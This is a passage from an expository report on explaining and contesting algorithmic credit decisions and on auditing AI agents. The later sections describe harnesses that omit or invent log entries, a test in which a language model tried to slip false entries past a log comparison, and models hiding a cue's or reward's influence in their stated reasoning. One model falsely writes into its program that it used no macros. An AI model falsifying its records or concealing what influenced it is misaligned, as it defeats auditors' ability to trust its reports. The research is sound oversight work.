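Ustun and colleagues tested models on data from 30,000 credit card customers, varying a setting that makes a model use fewer features. Raising the setting hardly affected accuracy, but it left some people with no way to get approved and made approval harder to reach for the rest. Among those who could still get approved, the median person had to move at least one feature by 20 percentiles at the lowest setting and by 39 at the highest. The others had no way to get approved because the model used a feature recording whether they had ever defaulted, which they couldn't change. A developer could replace that feature with one recording recent defaults.

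In another test, the researchers left everyone under 35 out of the training data, because young adults are often missing from credit records. The median change that young adults needed rose from 14 to 66 percentiles. Both tests relied on the researchers' assumptions about what people can change, and no borrowers tried to make the changes. Some of the computed changes would also be poor advice. For example, one list for a 28-year-old included having one payment 60 to 89 days late instead of none.

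### Hidden assumptions

Barocas and colleagues identify four assumptions behind treating such explanations as useful advice. One is that a change in a feature corresponds to something a person can do. Suppose the lender also gave points for time in the same job. The applicant could earn 3,000 more by changing employers, but she would lose those points and might be refused again. If she waited for a raise, her time in the job would grow along with her income, so a raise of less than 3,000 might be enough.

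A computer also cannot tell from the data alone which change is smallest, because the answer depends on how the changes are measured. Measured in money, 1,500 less debt is a smaller change than 3,000 more income. But software usually scales each feature by how much it varies among applicants. If incomes typically vary by 15,000 and debts by 5,000, the change in income is 0.2 of the usual variation and the change in debt is 0.3, so the change in income is smaller. Neither calculation includes whether the applicant has savings or could work more hours.

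Explanations also tend to leave out the rest of a person's life. The applicant may want to leave her job for one with better health insurance, even if staying would help her score.

The last assumption is that the model stays the same, responds consistently to each feature, and gives only yes-or-no answers. Lenders regularly retrain their models, so the applicant might pay off 1,500 of debt only to find that the formula has changed. Wachter and colleagues have suggested treating a counterfactual as a promise the lender must keep. Lenders also set interest rates, so an applicant who learns how to qualify for an expensive loan may not learn how to qualify for a cheap one.

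A lender could tailor its advice better if it knew more about an applicant's health, family and plans. Barocas and colleagues call this an autonomy paradox, because the lender would have to invade her privacy and guess what is good for her to support her autonomy. Offering several explanations reduces the guesswork, since she can choose among them, but each additional explanation reveals more about the lender's model.

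### Several explanations of one decision

In the loan example, anyone who knows the formula can see why two explanations differ, but with a complicated model there may be nobody who can tell. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) compared six post-hoc explanation methods on eight models and four datasets and found that the methods often disagreed. Of the practitioners interviewed for the study, 84 per cent said they encountered such disagreements in their daily work, and they seemed to have no principled way of resolving them.

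In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) applied four attribution methods to one model's result for one person. The methods did not all rank the same feature as most important. On a German credit dataset with 20 features, a single counterfactual method could produce more than 100 different explanations for each person.

Explanations also depend on details of the model that hardly affect its decisions. Bordt and colleagues trained two models on the same medical data, and the models agreed in 94 per cent of cases. The attributions differed even for a patient on whom the models agreed. On another dataset, they trained one model to 96 per cent accuracy and another of the same kind on random labels, from which it could learn nothing useful. The Shapley explanations of the two models were hard to tell apart.

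Bordt and colleagues conclude that a complicated model has no unique true reason for a decision. That seems right, but an explanation can still be false, such as the claim that the loan applicant would have been approved with 500 less debt. Methods that measure different things can give different explanations without any of them being wrong. The harm comes when a lender presents one of many true explanations as the reason for its decision.

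### When the lender chooses the explanation

Developers looking for faults in their own model want the most informative explanation of a decision. A lender that expects a complaint has an interest in giving the explanation that is hardest to challenge, and because so many are available, it may be able to do so without lying.

*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an invented loan applicant, Alice. The lender tells her that she would have got the loan with €10,000 more income and two more years of work. She gets a raise, applies again two years later and succeeds. But she would also have got the original loan if she had been a man. The lender had said it preferred explanations with the fewest changes, yet it withheld the one that changed only her gender.

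Hinns and colleagues define an explanation as cherry-picked if it doesn't rank first under the criterion the lender is supposed to use. A lender can get around this by choosing the criterion after seeing the explanations. In another of their examples, the explanation with the fewest changes includes the applicant's gender. If the lender claims instead to minimise the total size of the changes, an explanation that leaves out gender ranks first. Both criteria are common in research, so an auditor would have little reason to object.

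They found that auditors could rarely detect cherry-picking, even with full access to how the lender produced its explanations, because valid explanations varied so much that the deliberately selected ones did not stand out. They therefore recommend standard, reproducible procedures over attempts to catch cherry-picking afterwards. For instance, a lender could publish a cryptographic commitment to its explanation procedure alongside its commitment to its scoring rule. This would stop it from changing the criterion after seeing the results, but it could still choose a convenient criterion at the start.

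A lender can also shape the model or its explanation to hide discrimination. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues showed in *Fairwashing* (2019) that a simple set of rules can closely match an unfair model's decisions while looking considerably fairer. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reviews related work in which standard attribution methods showed no sign of a problem in models that discriminated.

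Such manipulation can sometimes be detected. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) repeated one such manipulation and reports that its measure of explanation quality always scored the correct explanation above the others. But the researchers knew which feature the model relied on, and an auditor usually would not.

Bordt and colleagues recommend that examiners ignore the lender's explanations and test the model directly. Examiners need to run the model anyway to check whether an explanation is true, and they can use the same access to look for discrimination. This is good advice for a regulator, but the applicant usually has only a letter, so she depends on someone else to do the testing.

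### A true explanation of a wrong score

Suppose the lender's records still include a loan of 2,000 that the applicant has repaid. She owes 7,000 rather than the recorded 9,000, so she should have scored 32 instead of 24. Both explanations of her score are still accurate, because they describe how the formula calculated it from the recorded figures.

The counterfactual about debt might reveal the mistake, because if the lender writes that the applicant would have passed with a debt of 7,500, she may notice that she already owes less. But if it writes only about income, she will probably miss the error. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, discuss a similar mortgage refusal and conclude that the bank should simply ask the applicant to confirm the data it holds about her.

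Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, argue that standard explanations can reveal that a model made an error in a person's case or a similar one, but cannot establish that the decision about her was wrong. In one of their examples, a model trained on German credit data refused an applicant a loan of 1,344 but would have approved her for 1,382. It makes little sense to approve someone only if she asks for more, but the mistake could be the approval of the larger loan, in which case the refusal was correct.

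The model in this example was right in only 68 per cent of test cases. Approving everybody would have done better, since 70 per cent of the people in the dataset were good borrowers. The example proves the logical point but does not show how often a lender's model behaves this way. Freiesleben and colleagues also give formal counterexamples in which the decision about a person is correct, but an explanation reveals a real fault in how the model treats similar cases.

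They propose three kinds of evidence that could overturn a decision by the lender's own standards. The simplest is proof that the lender used false data, as with the repaid loan. This proof works only if the model gives the right answer when the data is correct, which a lender that relies on the model can hardly deny.

Another kind of evidence is disagreement among equally good models. Suppose the lender trains 100 models that differ only in arbitrary choices, such as the random starting numbers, and 30 of them would approve the applicant. Since approval and refusal can't both be correct for the same figures, at least 30 of the models are wrong about her. Freiesleben and colleagues want lenders to disclose such disagreement. The disagreement is a good reason to look at her case again, but it doesn't mean that this refusal has a 30 per cent chance of being wrong, because the 70 models that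 refuse her, including the lender's, are either all correct or all wrong.

The applicant can also present facts that the model left out, such as a signed contract for future work. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that ideal predictions from more information never lead to more wrong decisions on average, but the proof applies only to a lender that approves everyone who is more likely than not to repay. Suppose a lender requires a 90 per cent chance of repayment and approves a group whose members have a 92 per cent chance. New information then divides the group into halves with chances of 99 and 85 per cent, and the lender refuses the second half. This may reduce its losses, but most of the people it refuses would have repaid. More information is still likely to help an applicant who chooses what to submit.

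Huang and Grote are somewhat more optimistic about explanations because they set a lower standard. They ask whether the information shows a serious enough possibility of error to start a review, not whether it justifies reversing the decision. In their example, a hospital's model predicts that a vegan man is at high risk of chronic fatigue, and the explanation is that he would be at low risk if he ate meat. Vegan diets often contain less iron, so the pattern is reasonable. But he has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron. The explanation gives him a reason to object, if he or someone helping him knows enough medicine to see it.

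Explanations can provide stronger evidence when the complaint is discrimination. If an applicant can show that she would have got the loan as a man, with everything else unchanged, she doesn't need to prove that she would have repaid it. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave such complaints out of their analysis.

Even an explanation of a correct credit score does not justify the rule that produced it. It can show that a unit of debt lowers the applicant's score twice as much as a unit of income raises it, but not why the lender chose those weights. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) makes this distinction for credit scoring and argues that a justification must explain why the lender considers the data it used relevant.

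### Models that people can read directly

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has argued since 2018 that organisations should stop explaining opaque models in high-stakes decisions and instead use models that people can read directly, such as short lists of rules, small decision trees and points tables. An explanation of an opaque model is a separate, simpler account that may not match what the model does. With a readable model, people can examine the rule that produced the decision. Rudin also disputes that readable models must be less accurate, especially for data with meaningful features such as income and debt.

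One test by Freiesleben and colleagues happens to fit this view. On the German credit data, a decision tree with at most three questions was right in 73 per cent of test cases, compared with 68 per cent for the much deeper tree that refused the request for 1,344. This is weak support because the deep tree had no size limit and learned accidental details of the training data. A well-built complex model might have been more accurate than both.

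The small tree also refused a good borrower because of the state of her current account and the length of the loan she wanted, which was more than 31 months. Anyone could follow the rule, but it was wrong about her. Readable models can also leave people without recourse, as the tests by Ustun and colleagues showed.

The loan formula is about as readable as a model can be, but it still has many counterfactual explanations, and its attributions still depend on the baseline. An applicant who has the formula, however, doesn't have to trust the lender's choice of explanation. She can work out what 1,000 less debt would do, and she would immediately notice an odd rule such as a bonus for borrowing more. Bordt and colleagues expect readable models to escape most of their criticism, but in 2022 they knew of no research that had tested such models where the parties' interests conflict. The lender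 would still have to prove that it used the published formula and accept that competitors and applicants could study it.

### What the applicant, the officer and the auditor need

To plan her next application, the applicant needs counterfactual explanations, preferably several, that involve changes she can make. She also needs to know until what date the lender will honour them. Attributions are less useful for this because they don't show how much she has to change.

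If she wants to contest the refusal, she needs different information. Huang and Grote point out that people usually cannot easily change the features relevant to a discrimination complaint, such as race and gender, so explanations designed for recourse leave them out. These features also need to be tested in combination, because a model might reject a Black woman whom it would also have rejected as a white woman or as a Black man, but accepted as a white man. Five such features, each with one alternative value, give 31 combinations to test.

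Huang and Grote therefore propose, much as Stewart does, that a decision subject put a limited number of her own questions to the model, with the help of a case worker who knows the law and the system. The subject may run out of questions before finding the problem. Before asking any, she should see the figures the lender used, since she can check those without understanding the model.

The loan officer's interests are closer to those of the model's developers, so a self-serving explanation is less of a concern. An attribution that shows a large deduction for debt could prompt the officer to check the 9,000 figure against the file, but it would not show that the model is unreliable for this kind of applicant. Conflicting predictions from equally good models could show that, though experiments would need to test whether officers respond well to such information.

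An auditor should treat the lender's explanation as a claim to test. If the refusal letter states that 1,500 less debt would have been enough, the auditor can run the model with a debt of 7,500 and see whether the score reaches 30. The auditor has to choose which other changes to test to find out whether the lender withheld a more damaging explanation. Checking whether the score was right also requires the applicant's true figures and evidence of how well the model predicts repayment for people like her.

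## Tests of whether AI systems' records and stated reasons can be trusted

Suppose the lender gives its loan files to an AI agent. The agent fetches each credit report, runs the scoring formula, and writes the loan officer a note recommending approval or refusal, with reasons. A month later, an auditor has the log of what the agent did and the reasons in its notes. Researchers have tested how far such evidence can be trusted, though mostly on coding tasks and quiz questions.

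### Who writes an agent's log

A language model only produces text. A program around it, the *harness*, sends the model its instructions, carries out the actions it requests (such as opening a file), and returns the results. The harness usually also writes the log. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested how far someone who did not see the events can trust such a log.

A survey of sixteen agent frameworks with public source code found none that keeps a log an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three keep a log that the software only adds to, in one case with a checksum that it computes itself. The other thirteen keep nothing of the kind. A language model read the code for the survey and had to quote a file and line for every verdict. A model from another company agreed on fifteen of the sixteen frameworks and also found no checkable log. The survey left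 out products whose code is not public, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, and these may do better.

Logs already lose information unintentionally. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, accepts one action at a time. If the model's reply contains more than one, the harness rejects it and prompts the model for a single action, but logs neither the reply nor the rejection. This happened in most of SWE-agent's 28 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Every entry in such a log is true, but a reader can't tell from the log that anything is missing. Of the 365 unaltered logs in the study, 33 would have misled a reader, and nearly all of those came from SWE-agent.

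The test of 28 omissions and false entries that Zhao and colleagues cite also comes from this study. The researchers made a harness called aider leave out the model's reply in 14 runs and add a sentence the model never produced in another 14. The hash chain over aider's own log verified in all 28. The proofs about completeness already imply that a hash chain can't reveal a missing entry. The 14 runs with invented sentences show that it doesn't protect against false entries either, because the harness computes the chain over whatever it writes.

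### What a reader can tell from the log

Dai and colleagues tested whether a careful reader could spot a false log without any seal. They had five harnesses carry out fourteen coding tasks, twice each, with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 as the model. Eight tasks re-created failures from real software incidents, and six came from a standard set of software bugs. Three language models and a panel of volunteers then read the logs and had to say what had gone wrong with the software and whether anyone had altered the log.

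For the question about alterations, the researchers removed, added, or rewrote one entry in each of 115 logs. A rewrite might, for example, turn a failed test into a passed one. They used only changes subtle enough that a strong model shown both versions side by side could not pick out the altered one more often than chance.

| Reader | Named the fault | Called an altered log altered | Called a clean log altered |
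|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91% of runs | 49% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% of runs | 85% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81% of runs | 49% | 20% |
| People, by majority | 11 of 14 tasks | 37% | 10% |

The logs were informative, since no model named the fault in more than 17 per cent of runs when given only the finished code. But the models were poor at noticing when logs had been altered. Gemini caught the most alterations, but it also suspected that two in five unaltered logs had been changed.

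Missing entries were the hardest for the models to notice. When the researchers asked directly whether aider's logs were faithful, Sonnet rejected 7 of the 14 logs that were missing a reply, but also 5 of 13 faithful ones. DeepSeek rejected 8 of the 14 and 11 of 14 faithful ones. Both models caught more of the invented sentences, with Sonnet catching all 14 and DeepSeek 11. But when Sonnet was asked only what had happened in the run, it quoted the invented sentence as the agent's own report every time.

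The models also overrated their evidence. They had to quote the passages behind their answers and label the answers that rested on more than the agent's own words. A mechanical check put the actual share of such answers at 69 per cent for Sonnet, 41 for Gemini and 48 for DeepSeek. The models' labels put it 18, 55 and 46 percentage points higher, respectively. An auditor who uses a language model to read the lender's logs might therefore be told that the agent verified the applicant's income when the only evidence is the agent's statement that it did.

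### A second log outside the harness

Dai and colleagues then added a second log, kept outside the harness, that the harness cannot write to. It records every message between the harness and the model, every process that starts, and every file that changes. Software then compares the two logs. If an entry appears only in the outside log, the harness left it out, and if an entry appears only in the harness's log, the harness invented or changed it.

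The comparison exposed all 28 of aider's false logs. In a stricter test, the researchers fixed the comparison rules before making 84 new runs with GPT-5.5. The comparison caught 64 of 66 altered logs, and its search for invented or changed entries flagged none of the 84 clean logs. Its search for missing entries reported gaps in 15 of the clean logs, but these gaps were real, since SWE-agent had dropped some of the model's requests.

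An earlier test shows why it matters that the rules came first. Harnesses legitimately write some text of their own, which the comparison has to ignore. With the exemptions the researchers had listed in advance, the search for invented entries wrongly flagged 37 of 115 clean logs. After the researchers read the logs and extended that list, it flagged one.

The researchers also gave a language model the rules and the outside log, and asked it to get a false entry past the comparison. Over two rounds, all 65 attempts with newly written text failed, but the original rules accepted all 35 attempts that repeated a genuine sentence from the same log. A stricter version, in which each outside entry could be matched to only one entry in the harness's log, stopped every attempt in the second round.

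A harness can also give the model false information, which then enters the record of their messages. In one experiment, software changed a failed test result to a pass before the model saw it. The record of processes revealed this in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide, because a program that fails normally ends with a different exit code, a number that indicates success or failure. Loan files have no such code, so if the lender's harness changed the applicant's debt from 7,000 to 9,000 before the model saw it, the auditor would need the credit bureau's copy to find out.

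The outside log is incomplete even for coding tasks. The last result of a run never goes back to the model, so the log holds only its exit code. The tasks took at most seven minutes each, and the researchers ran the whole set-up themselves. Whoever runs the outside log could also falsify it. To check the log, the researchers retrieved the AI company's stored copies of all 708 model calls in the GPT-5.5 runs, and these matched it exactly. The applicant would want the same check, because the lender would probably run both the agent and the log used to verify what it did.

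### What it costs to check and record each action

Lenders might object that this recording would slow their systems down. Nian and colleagues measured Aegis, their program that sits between a language model and its tools. Aegis checks each action before it happens, then allows it, blocks it or refers it to a person, and writes a signed and chained record of the decision.

Over 1,000 consecutive actions, Aegis added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and 99 per cent of the delays were at most 23.1 milliseconds. Nobody at the lender would notice this, because a language model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond. Nian and colleagues also sent Aegis 500 harmless actions, such as reading files, and it wrongly stopped six of them (1.2 per cent). At that rate, an agent that takes 5,000 actions a day would be stopped needlessly about 60 times a day, and dealing with those stops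 could burden the lender far more than the delay.

Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in the test, but the researchers chose the attacks themselves, and 48 is a small sample. Even if the attacks had been chosen at random, a program that misses one attack in 17 on average would block all 48 about one time in twenty.

Their evidence on existing projects is a scan of six well-known open-source agents, which found 617 security weaknesses, 269 of them classed as critical. Nearly two-thirds involved tools that accept whatever the model sends without checking it. Such weaknesses make an agent's records harder to trust, but the scan did not measure whether anybody could audit the agents.

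The records Aegis writes reach the highest of Nian and colleagues' four integrity levels, but the aider test shows that this guarantees little unless Aegis runs outside the audited party's control.

### When the logs are gone

Sometimes an auditor has only the finished text. For example, several agents may have written parts of a report on the applicant, and somebody may have copied it into an email with no record of which agent wrote which part.

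Nian and colleagues describe a method that can recover some of this information. While each agent writes, software slightly biases its choice of words according to a secret key. The bias is too weak for a reader to notice, but an auditor with the keys can detect it statistically and work out which agent wrote each passage. In tests with four to six agents, the method assigned 82 to 87 per cent of tokens (words or parts of words) to the right agent. In a harder test, the researchers removed everything that identified the agents. The method's rate of correct attribution was then only 21.5 to 24.5 per cent, compared with 0 to 4.2 per cent for other methods.

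A lender that wants this safeguard has to install it before the agents start writing. The method also identifies only which agent wrote a passage, so an auditor who learns that the income-checking agent wrote a paragraph still can't tell whether that agent opened the payslips. All these tools come from the same group of researchers, who note that nobody has yet combined them in one complete audit.

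### Planting a cue to test stated reasons

A complete and honest log would contain the agent's stated reasons word for word, but those reasons may have had nothing to do with its recommendation. Unlike a scoring formula, a language model can write out its reasoning before it answers. Researchers call this text a *chain of thought*, and call it *faithful* if it reports what influenced the answer.

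Researchers cannot directly observe what influences a model's answer, so they introduce a known influence. They ask a question, ask it again with a cue such as "I think the answer is C", and look at the cases in which the answer changes to match the cue. The score is the share of these cases in which the model's reasoning mentions the cue's influence. If the cue changes 40 answers and the reasoning mentions its influence in 10 of those cases, the score is 25 per cent.

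The choice of questions and cues affects what the score means. *CRoS* (2026) uses only questions that the model answers correctly without help, and adds cues that suggest a wrong answer. If the model then changes its answer, the change is unlikely to be one of its ordinary mistakes. The questions are open rather than multiple choice, which makes the model less likely to arrive at the suggested answer by luck.

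Tests also need a rule for what counts as admitting that a cue influenced a decision. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of reasoning: reasoning that never mentions the cue, reasoning that mentions it without relying on it, and reasoning that uses it as a reason. The second kind can mislead an auditor. For example, a note that reads "the branch manager suggests refusal, but I will judge the file on its merits" mentions the manager's view but denies that it had any effect.

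### What the cue tests have found

The first well-known results date from 2023, when Turpin and colleagues tested models with cues such as an answer credited to an expert, and worked examples in which the position of the right answer followed a pattern. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts that the cues systematically shifted the models' answers on a set of hard reasoning tasks but did not appear in the written reasoning.

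In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two models trained to reason at length, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. Claude's stated reasoning acknowledged the influence of a cue in 25 per cent of cases, and DeepSeek-R1's did so in 39 per cent. Unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer than faithful reasoning, so an auditor should not take an explanation's length and detail as evidence that it is faithful. When training led models to exploit cues for higher rewards, their reasoning acknowledged this less than 2 per cent of the time.

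Young repeated the test in early 2026 on twelve models whose weights anyone can download. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions once without a cue and once with each of six cues, giving 41,832 answers in all. The cues changed 10,276 answers. The rate at which models admitted a cue's influence ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did. Models admitted the influence of a user's opinion in 53.9 per cent of cases, but that of appeals to consistency in only 35.5 per cent.

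These rates are higher than those from 2025, but some of the difference may come from how researchers classify cases. Young classified the same 10,276 cases in three ways, and the overall rate varied by 12.9 percentage points. For cues that gave the user's opinion, two of the methods agreed barely more often than expected by chance.

Young also compared the models' working text with the final answers that users see. Using a keyword search, Young found references to the cue in about 87.5 per cent of the working texts but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. Young suggests that the models systematically suppress acknowledgement of the cue, but the final answers may omit it because they are short and leave out most of the working. Either way, a lender that stores only the agent's note to the officer loses much of the evidence, so it should keep the working text as well.

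Two other experiments from 2026 avoid some of the problems with quiz questions. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserts the cue into the model's working text. One planted line tells the model to leave Einstein out of an answer because pseudo-scientific groups have misused his name. As the title indicates, such lines influence the models' answers, but the models do not disclose this influence.

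The other experiment appears in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, an Anthropic paper by Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026). A user asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number. With no other instructions, the model always gave one. When its background instructions contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, it almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. This is easy to interpret because the right behaviour is obvious, but the researchers found that the result depended on the exact wording of the prompt.

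Baker and colleagues, whom Young cites, are more hopeful. They argue that written reasoning can help people catch dangerous behaviour even if it is an imperfect account of how the model works. An agent that has to plan a fraud in writing may reveal it there, but a slight bias towards a user's opinion needs no planning and may leave no trace. For a lender, slight bias is probably the more common danger, since unfair treatment of an applicant because of her surname would be more like the bias in the cue tests than a fraud planned in writing.

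### Reading a model's internal activity

Even the more hopeful view depends on models continuing to do their difficult thinking in writing. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that this is becoming less certain. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

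One response is to examine a language model's *activations*, the long lists of numbers it uses to represent text. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a way to turn these into readable text. One copy of the model converts an activation into a written description, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. The idea is that the second copy can only do this if the description contains real information about the activation.

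This method has uncovered things that the models did not say. In one case, Claude Mythos Preview had to write a program without macros, a kind of coding shortcut. It used one anyway and added a line to the program saying it had not. The translated activations referred to misleading whoever graded the work, but the written reasoning did not. The false line is also a small example of an agent falsifying its own record.

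Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and rigged its calculator to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. An auditor could see this discrepancy in the log, but not its cause. The translated activations suggested that the model had worked out 491 before the calculator responded, and a separate method of tracing the model's computation supported this. The answer was correct, but a user would have wrongly believed that it came from the calculator.

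The translations can be false. Some described phrases that did not appear in the text the model was reading, and such errors did not become rarer as training went on. Claims were more reliable when they concerned the general theme rather than specific details, and when they recurred across neighbouring words. The researchers could directly check claims about the text, but not claims about the model's reasoning, which are the ones an auditor would want to use.

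Anthropic also tested whether the method helps with a full investigation. Researchers had trained a model to have a hidden motive, and an automated auditor had to discover it. The auditor succeeded in only 12 to 15 per cent of attempts with the translations, compared with less than 3 per cent without them. The method also takes too much computation to apply to every word of a long record.

By December 2026, Anthropic was using tools of this kind to help monitor its models in everyday use. Lindsey describes translating internal activity into text as promising but not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Outside auditors can't use such tools without access to the model's internals, and a lender that rents its model from an AI company usually doesn't have that access either.

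### What a stated reason is worth to an auditor

A second writer can prove that the agent wrote "refused because of high debt" at 10:02, but not that debt led to the refusal. Dai and colleagues make the same point about their outside log, in which many entries are the agent's own words.

An auditor has good grounds to investigate if the agent's working text gives the applicant's surname as a reason for refusal, but learns much less if the text doesn't mention her surname. Suppose surnames swayed the agent in 100 of 1,000 refusals, and its working text mentions this in a quarter of those 100 cases and never mentions surnames in the others. Then 975 files contain no mention of a surname, and surnames swayed 75 of those. The chance that the surname mattered in a file that doesn't mention it is just under 8 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for all refusals. If the text mentioned the influence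 90 per cent of the time, that chance would fall to about 1 per cent. The auditor can't know which rate applies to the lender's agent, because the published rates come from other models answering quiz questions.

The auditor can do better by testing the lender's own agent with matched applications that differ only in the surname. Since a language model may give different answers to the same question, the auditor also has to resubmit some files unchanged. If the recommendation changes in 9 per cent of several hundred files with a new surname but in 2 per cent of the unchanged ones, surnames probably affect the recommendation, whatever reason appears in the agent's notes.

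The notes are still useful for the facts they contain. If the agent's note lists a debt of 9,000, the auditor can check it against the credit bureau's records, whether or not debt was the real reason for the refusal.

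## What experiments show about people overseeing AI

An audit usually comes after a decision has taken effect, whereas a loan officer can stop a mistake before it reaches the applicant. Suppose a lender's AI decides 1,000 applications and gets 50 wrong. The officer reviews all of them, corrects 40 per cent of the wrong decisions (20) and wrongly reverses 2 per cent of the 950 correct ones (19). After the review, 49 decisions are wrong, including 19 that the AI had got right.

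The benefit of review depends heavily on how often the AI is wrong. If it got 300 of the 1,000 decisions wrong, the same officer would catch 120 errors and wrongly reverse 14 correct decisions, leaving 194 errors. If it got 20 wrong, the officer would catch 8 and wrongly reverse about 20, leaving 32. With this officer's accuracy, review adds more errors than it removes whenever the AI is wrong in fewer than 1 in 21 decisions.

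### Sensitivity and threshold

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, analyse oversight with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study tasks such as spotting a tumour on a scan. The theory separates two things that determine an overseer's performance. *Sensitivity* is how well the overseer can tell wrong decisions from correct ones. The *threshold* is how much evidence of an error the overseer needs before intervening.

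Both can be calculated from the officer's results. H is the share of wrong decisions the officer catches, and F is the share of correct decisions the officer reverses:

d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −½ × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

Z turns a rate into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so a rate of one half becomes 0 and lower rates become negative. For the loan officer, Z(0.40) is −0.25 and Z(0.02) is −2.05. Sensitivity, d′, is therefore 1.80, and the threshold, c, is 1.15. An officer with a d′ of 0 would reverse correct and wrong decisions at the same rate. A high c means the officer rarely intervenes.

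The next table applies the formulas to other officers reviewing the same 1,000 decisions:

| Officer | Wrong decisions caught, of 50 | Correct decisions reversed, of 950 | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| The officer above | 20 | 19 | 49 |
| Same sensitivity, quicker to intervene | 30 | 58 | 78 |
| Same sensitivity, slower to intervene | 10 | 4 | 44 |
| Higher sensitivity (d′ = 2.5), same rate of wrong reversals | 34 | 19 | 35 |

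A manager who tells officers to override the AI more often may only lower their threshold for doing so. In the table, the lower threshold catches 10 more errors but creates 39 new ones. That could still be worthwhile if leaving an error in place does about four times as much harm as making a new one. The lender and the applicant may well disagree on whether it does, since the applicant loses her van if she is wrongly refused and the lender loses money if she is wrongly approved.

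To reduce errors substantially, the lender has to raise the officer's sensitivity. Langer and colleagues discuss how features of the task, the system and the person might affect that sensitivity. They also apply the theory to unfair decisions, where somebody first has to choose a standard of fairness because otherwise nobody can say which of the 1,000 decisions the officer should have caught.

### Overseeing current AI agents

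In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), one of the few experiments on people overseeing AI agents, 36 participants supervised agents that wrote software. Some of the code had silent defects, which give no obvious sign that something is wrong. Participants ran tests and inspected the output, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed such a defect. Some misread the evidence they had. Participants' confidence was about the same for every task, although their success at finding defects varied substantially.

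The paper therefore separates how well people think they are overseeing an agent, what they do, and whether their oversight works. A loan officer might open the applicant's file, check her income against her payslips and feel sure of the refusal. If the AI had mistakenly counted a loan she had already repaid, these checks wouldn't reveal the error, and the officer would still look diligent in the log. The experiment had 36 participants, so it can't establish how common this is, but it suggests that neither activity nor confidence is a safe measure of oversight.

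Much of the older research concerns automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite good evidence against it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises the usual distinction between errors of commission, where people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, where they miss a problem that the machine did not flag. A wrong decision alone doesn't prove either, because the person might have made the same mistake unaided. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on pathology, describes a stricter measure. Researchers ask people for a judgment, show them the AI's advice, and count how often they switch from a correct answer to the AI's wrong one.

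The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra work, and people who thought well of AI also corrected fewer. A loan officer may therefore be less likely to override a wrong AI recommendation if doing so takes twenty minutes of paperwork.

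### Biased recommendations in hiring

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested whether people correct an AI that favours one racial group. They gave 528 Americans four minutes to pick three of five job candidates to interview. Two qualified candidates were White and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the version. The fifth candidate was unqualified and was included to check that participants were paying attention. Each participant first chose without AI and then with simulated recommendations of varying bias.

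When participants chose candidates for high-status jobs without AI recommendations, they favoured the White candidates 49 per cent of the time. This rose to 90 per cent when the AI recommended only White candidates and fell to 9 per cent when it recommended only non-White candidates. When the AI's bias was milder, participants' choices did not differ significantly from the AI's. Even people who rated the recommendations as poor followed them to some extent. Their probability of favouring White candidates for high-status jobs dropped by 44.6 percentage points when the AI recommended only non-White candidates.

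Wilson and colleagues treat this as a loss of autonomy, in Prunkl's sense of acting on one's own values and reasons. Participants who showed no racial preference when choosing without AI followed the AI's bias when they had its recommendations. But the researchers had deliberately made the four qualified candidates about equally good, so following the AI was a reasonable way to break a tie. The experiment shows how easily a reviewer can pass on an AI's bias when the files give no strong reason to disagree, but not that people would pick a clearly worse candidate because an AI recommended one.

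### Professionals who often ignored the advice

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre studied people whose jobs are closer to the loan officer's. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany. Each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, either alone, with a "fair" AI, or with a "generic" AI that also used gender and nationality. The generic models for hiring and lending both favoured men strongly and Germans less strongly.

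The applicants were real people who had done a task earlier. In the hiring version, they had added up numbers for five minutes. In the lending version, they had received money and decided how much to pay back. The professionals earned more if the applicants they chose had done more sums or repaid more.

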